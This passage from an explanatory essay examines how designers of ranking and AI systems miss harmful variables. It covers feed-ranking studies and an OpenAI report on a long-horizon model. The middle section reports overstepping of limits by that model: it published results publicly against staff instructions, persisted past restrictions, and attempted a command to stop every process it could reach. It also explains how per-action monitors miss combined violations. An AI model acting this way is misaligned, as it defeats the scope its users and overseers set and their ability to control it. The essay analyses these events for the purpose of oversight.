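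The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter's ranking had selected, so it might do better with more choice. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the survey recorded only their immediate reactions. Milli and colleagues note that a study of Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on users' political polarisation after up to three months. The simulation also doesn't cover what happens when publishers change their posts to suit the ranking, as the Polish and Spanish parties said they had done.

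Northwestern University (2026) reports on a later, longer experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a newest-first feed and a revised feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Over two months, researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The revised feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. Like the angry face example, this suggests that a ranking can remove some harm with little downside. Penalising frequent posters could still bury something useful, such as a local reporter's updates during a flood.

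### Agents that keep trying

When an AI system works by itself for hours or days, its users also need it to stay within the scope they have authorised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that sometimes exceeded that scope during limited use inside the company. The company's existing pre-deployment tests hadn't detected this behaviour.

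In one case, staff told the model to share its results only on an internal messaging service. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to publish results on a public website. Staff quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. This did little harm, but no later revision could make the results private again.

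Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding its authority each time it tries again after an obstacle. If it gives up after three tries, it will exceed its authority in about 0.3% of tasks. If it tries 1,000 times, that rises to about 63%. A penalty for exceeding authority would have hardly changed the earlier models' scores, so testing them couldn't show that the penalty was needed.

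Alice's tests missed lava because her maps had none, but the company's tests may well have contained restrictions that earlier models weren't persistent enough to challenge. The same tests can therefore cover less when a developer's next model is more persistent. People had already thought of the general problem, since they had built the restrictions.

Many existing controls also checked one action at a time. An assistant might be allowed to read a confidential file, write a summary and send a message to a customer, but not to send the customer a summary of that file. A monitor has to check the actions together to detect this violation.

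OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. A new monitor follows the whole task and can pause it and alert the user. The company then restored limited access. It hasn't published dates for the incidents or the pause, but the model was back in use several weeks before the post appeared on 20 July 2026.

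The company tested the repair by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It timed out before it could run, so the low harm was partly luck.

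The replays are evidence that the company repaired faults it had already seen, but they can't measure how the model behaves in new situations. Some of the tests also came from the same incidents as the repairs. OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access, but that covers only several weeks of limited, monitored use by one company's staff. Even if they had run 300 long tasks without a serious incident, the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as 1 in 100. The result also doesn't carry over to a later, more persistent model, for the same reason that tests of earlier models didn't carry over to this one.

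The company concludes that no fixed set of tests can reveal every behaviour in advance. It therefore wants to combine testing with limited release, monitoring and the ability to pause, an approach that best suits low-stakes uses.

### The cases that nobody can list

| Case | Missing variable | Why it was missing | Who suspected it | How it came to light | Time until a change | What the change left out |
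|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Flattery | Known, but without a launch test | The company had discussed the risk | Use and feedback after release | About five days | Whether advice helps in the long run |
| Facebook's 2018 ranking | Hostile interaction | Hard to measure, and publishers adapted only after launch | Staff, in the case of emoji reactions | Surveys, complaints and internal research | About two years for a partial change | Most topics other than civic and health information |
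| Facebook's angry face | What the reaction meant | Known, but the formula treated all emotions alike | An employee | Internal research | About three years | Angry comments |
| Twitter's ranking | What users say they want | Platforms rarely ask | Outside researchers | An independent audit | Simulated only | Hostility towards the other side |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Staying within authorised scope | Earlier models gave up too soon | Developers, in general terms | Monitored internal use | Unpublished | Some minor overreach, and failures not yet seen |

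This table includes only omissions that someone noticed, so it overstates how often revision succeeds. If systems had 100 harmful omissions and people found five, the table could list all five but none of the other 95.

Studying only the known omissions also makes discovery look faster than it is. Suppose omissions take ten years on average to come to light, with the same chance of discovery each year. After three years, people would have found 26% of them, and those would have taken only 1.4 years on average. Someone who studied those cases would conclude that revision finds most problems within a year or two.

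Outsiders don't always hear about an omission after someone notices it. The public learned the details of Facebook's ranking because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents. OpenAI chose to publish its accounts and decided what to include. Conspicuous harms are also more likely to be recorded. The harm to the woman under the Cruise taxi was obvious, but a person who slowly comes to rely on a flattering chatbot may never complain.

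In every row, someone had suspected the problem, at least in general terms. This doesn't show that unforeseen omissions are rare, because nobody looks for omissions they can't imagine.

Two searches can show roughly how many omissions a system has. Suppose a company's staff find 20 omissions and outside auditors find ten, with five on both lists. The staff found half of what the auditors found, so if the searches were independent, the staff probably found about half of all the omissions, which puts the total at about 40. The two groups together found 25, which leaves about 15 unfound. But if both groups rely on the same logs and complaints, their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too low. It will also leave out any omission that doesn't show up in those logs or complaints, because neither group could find it.
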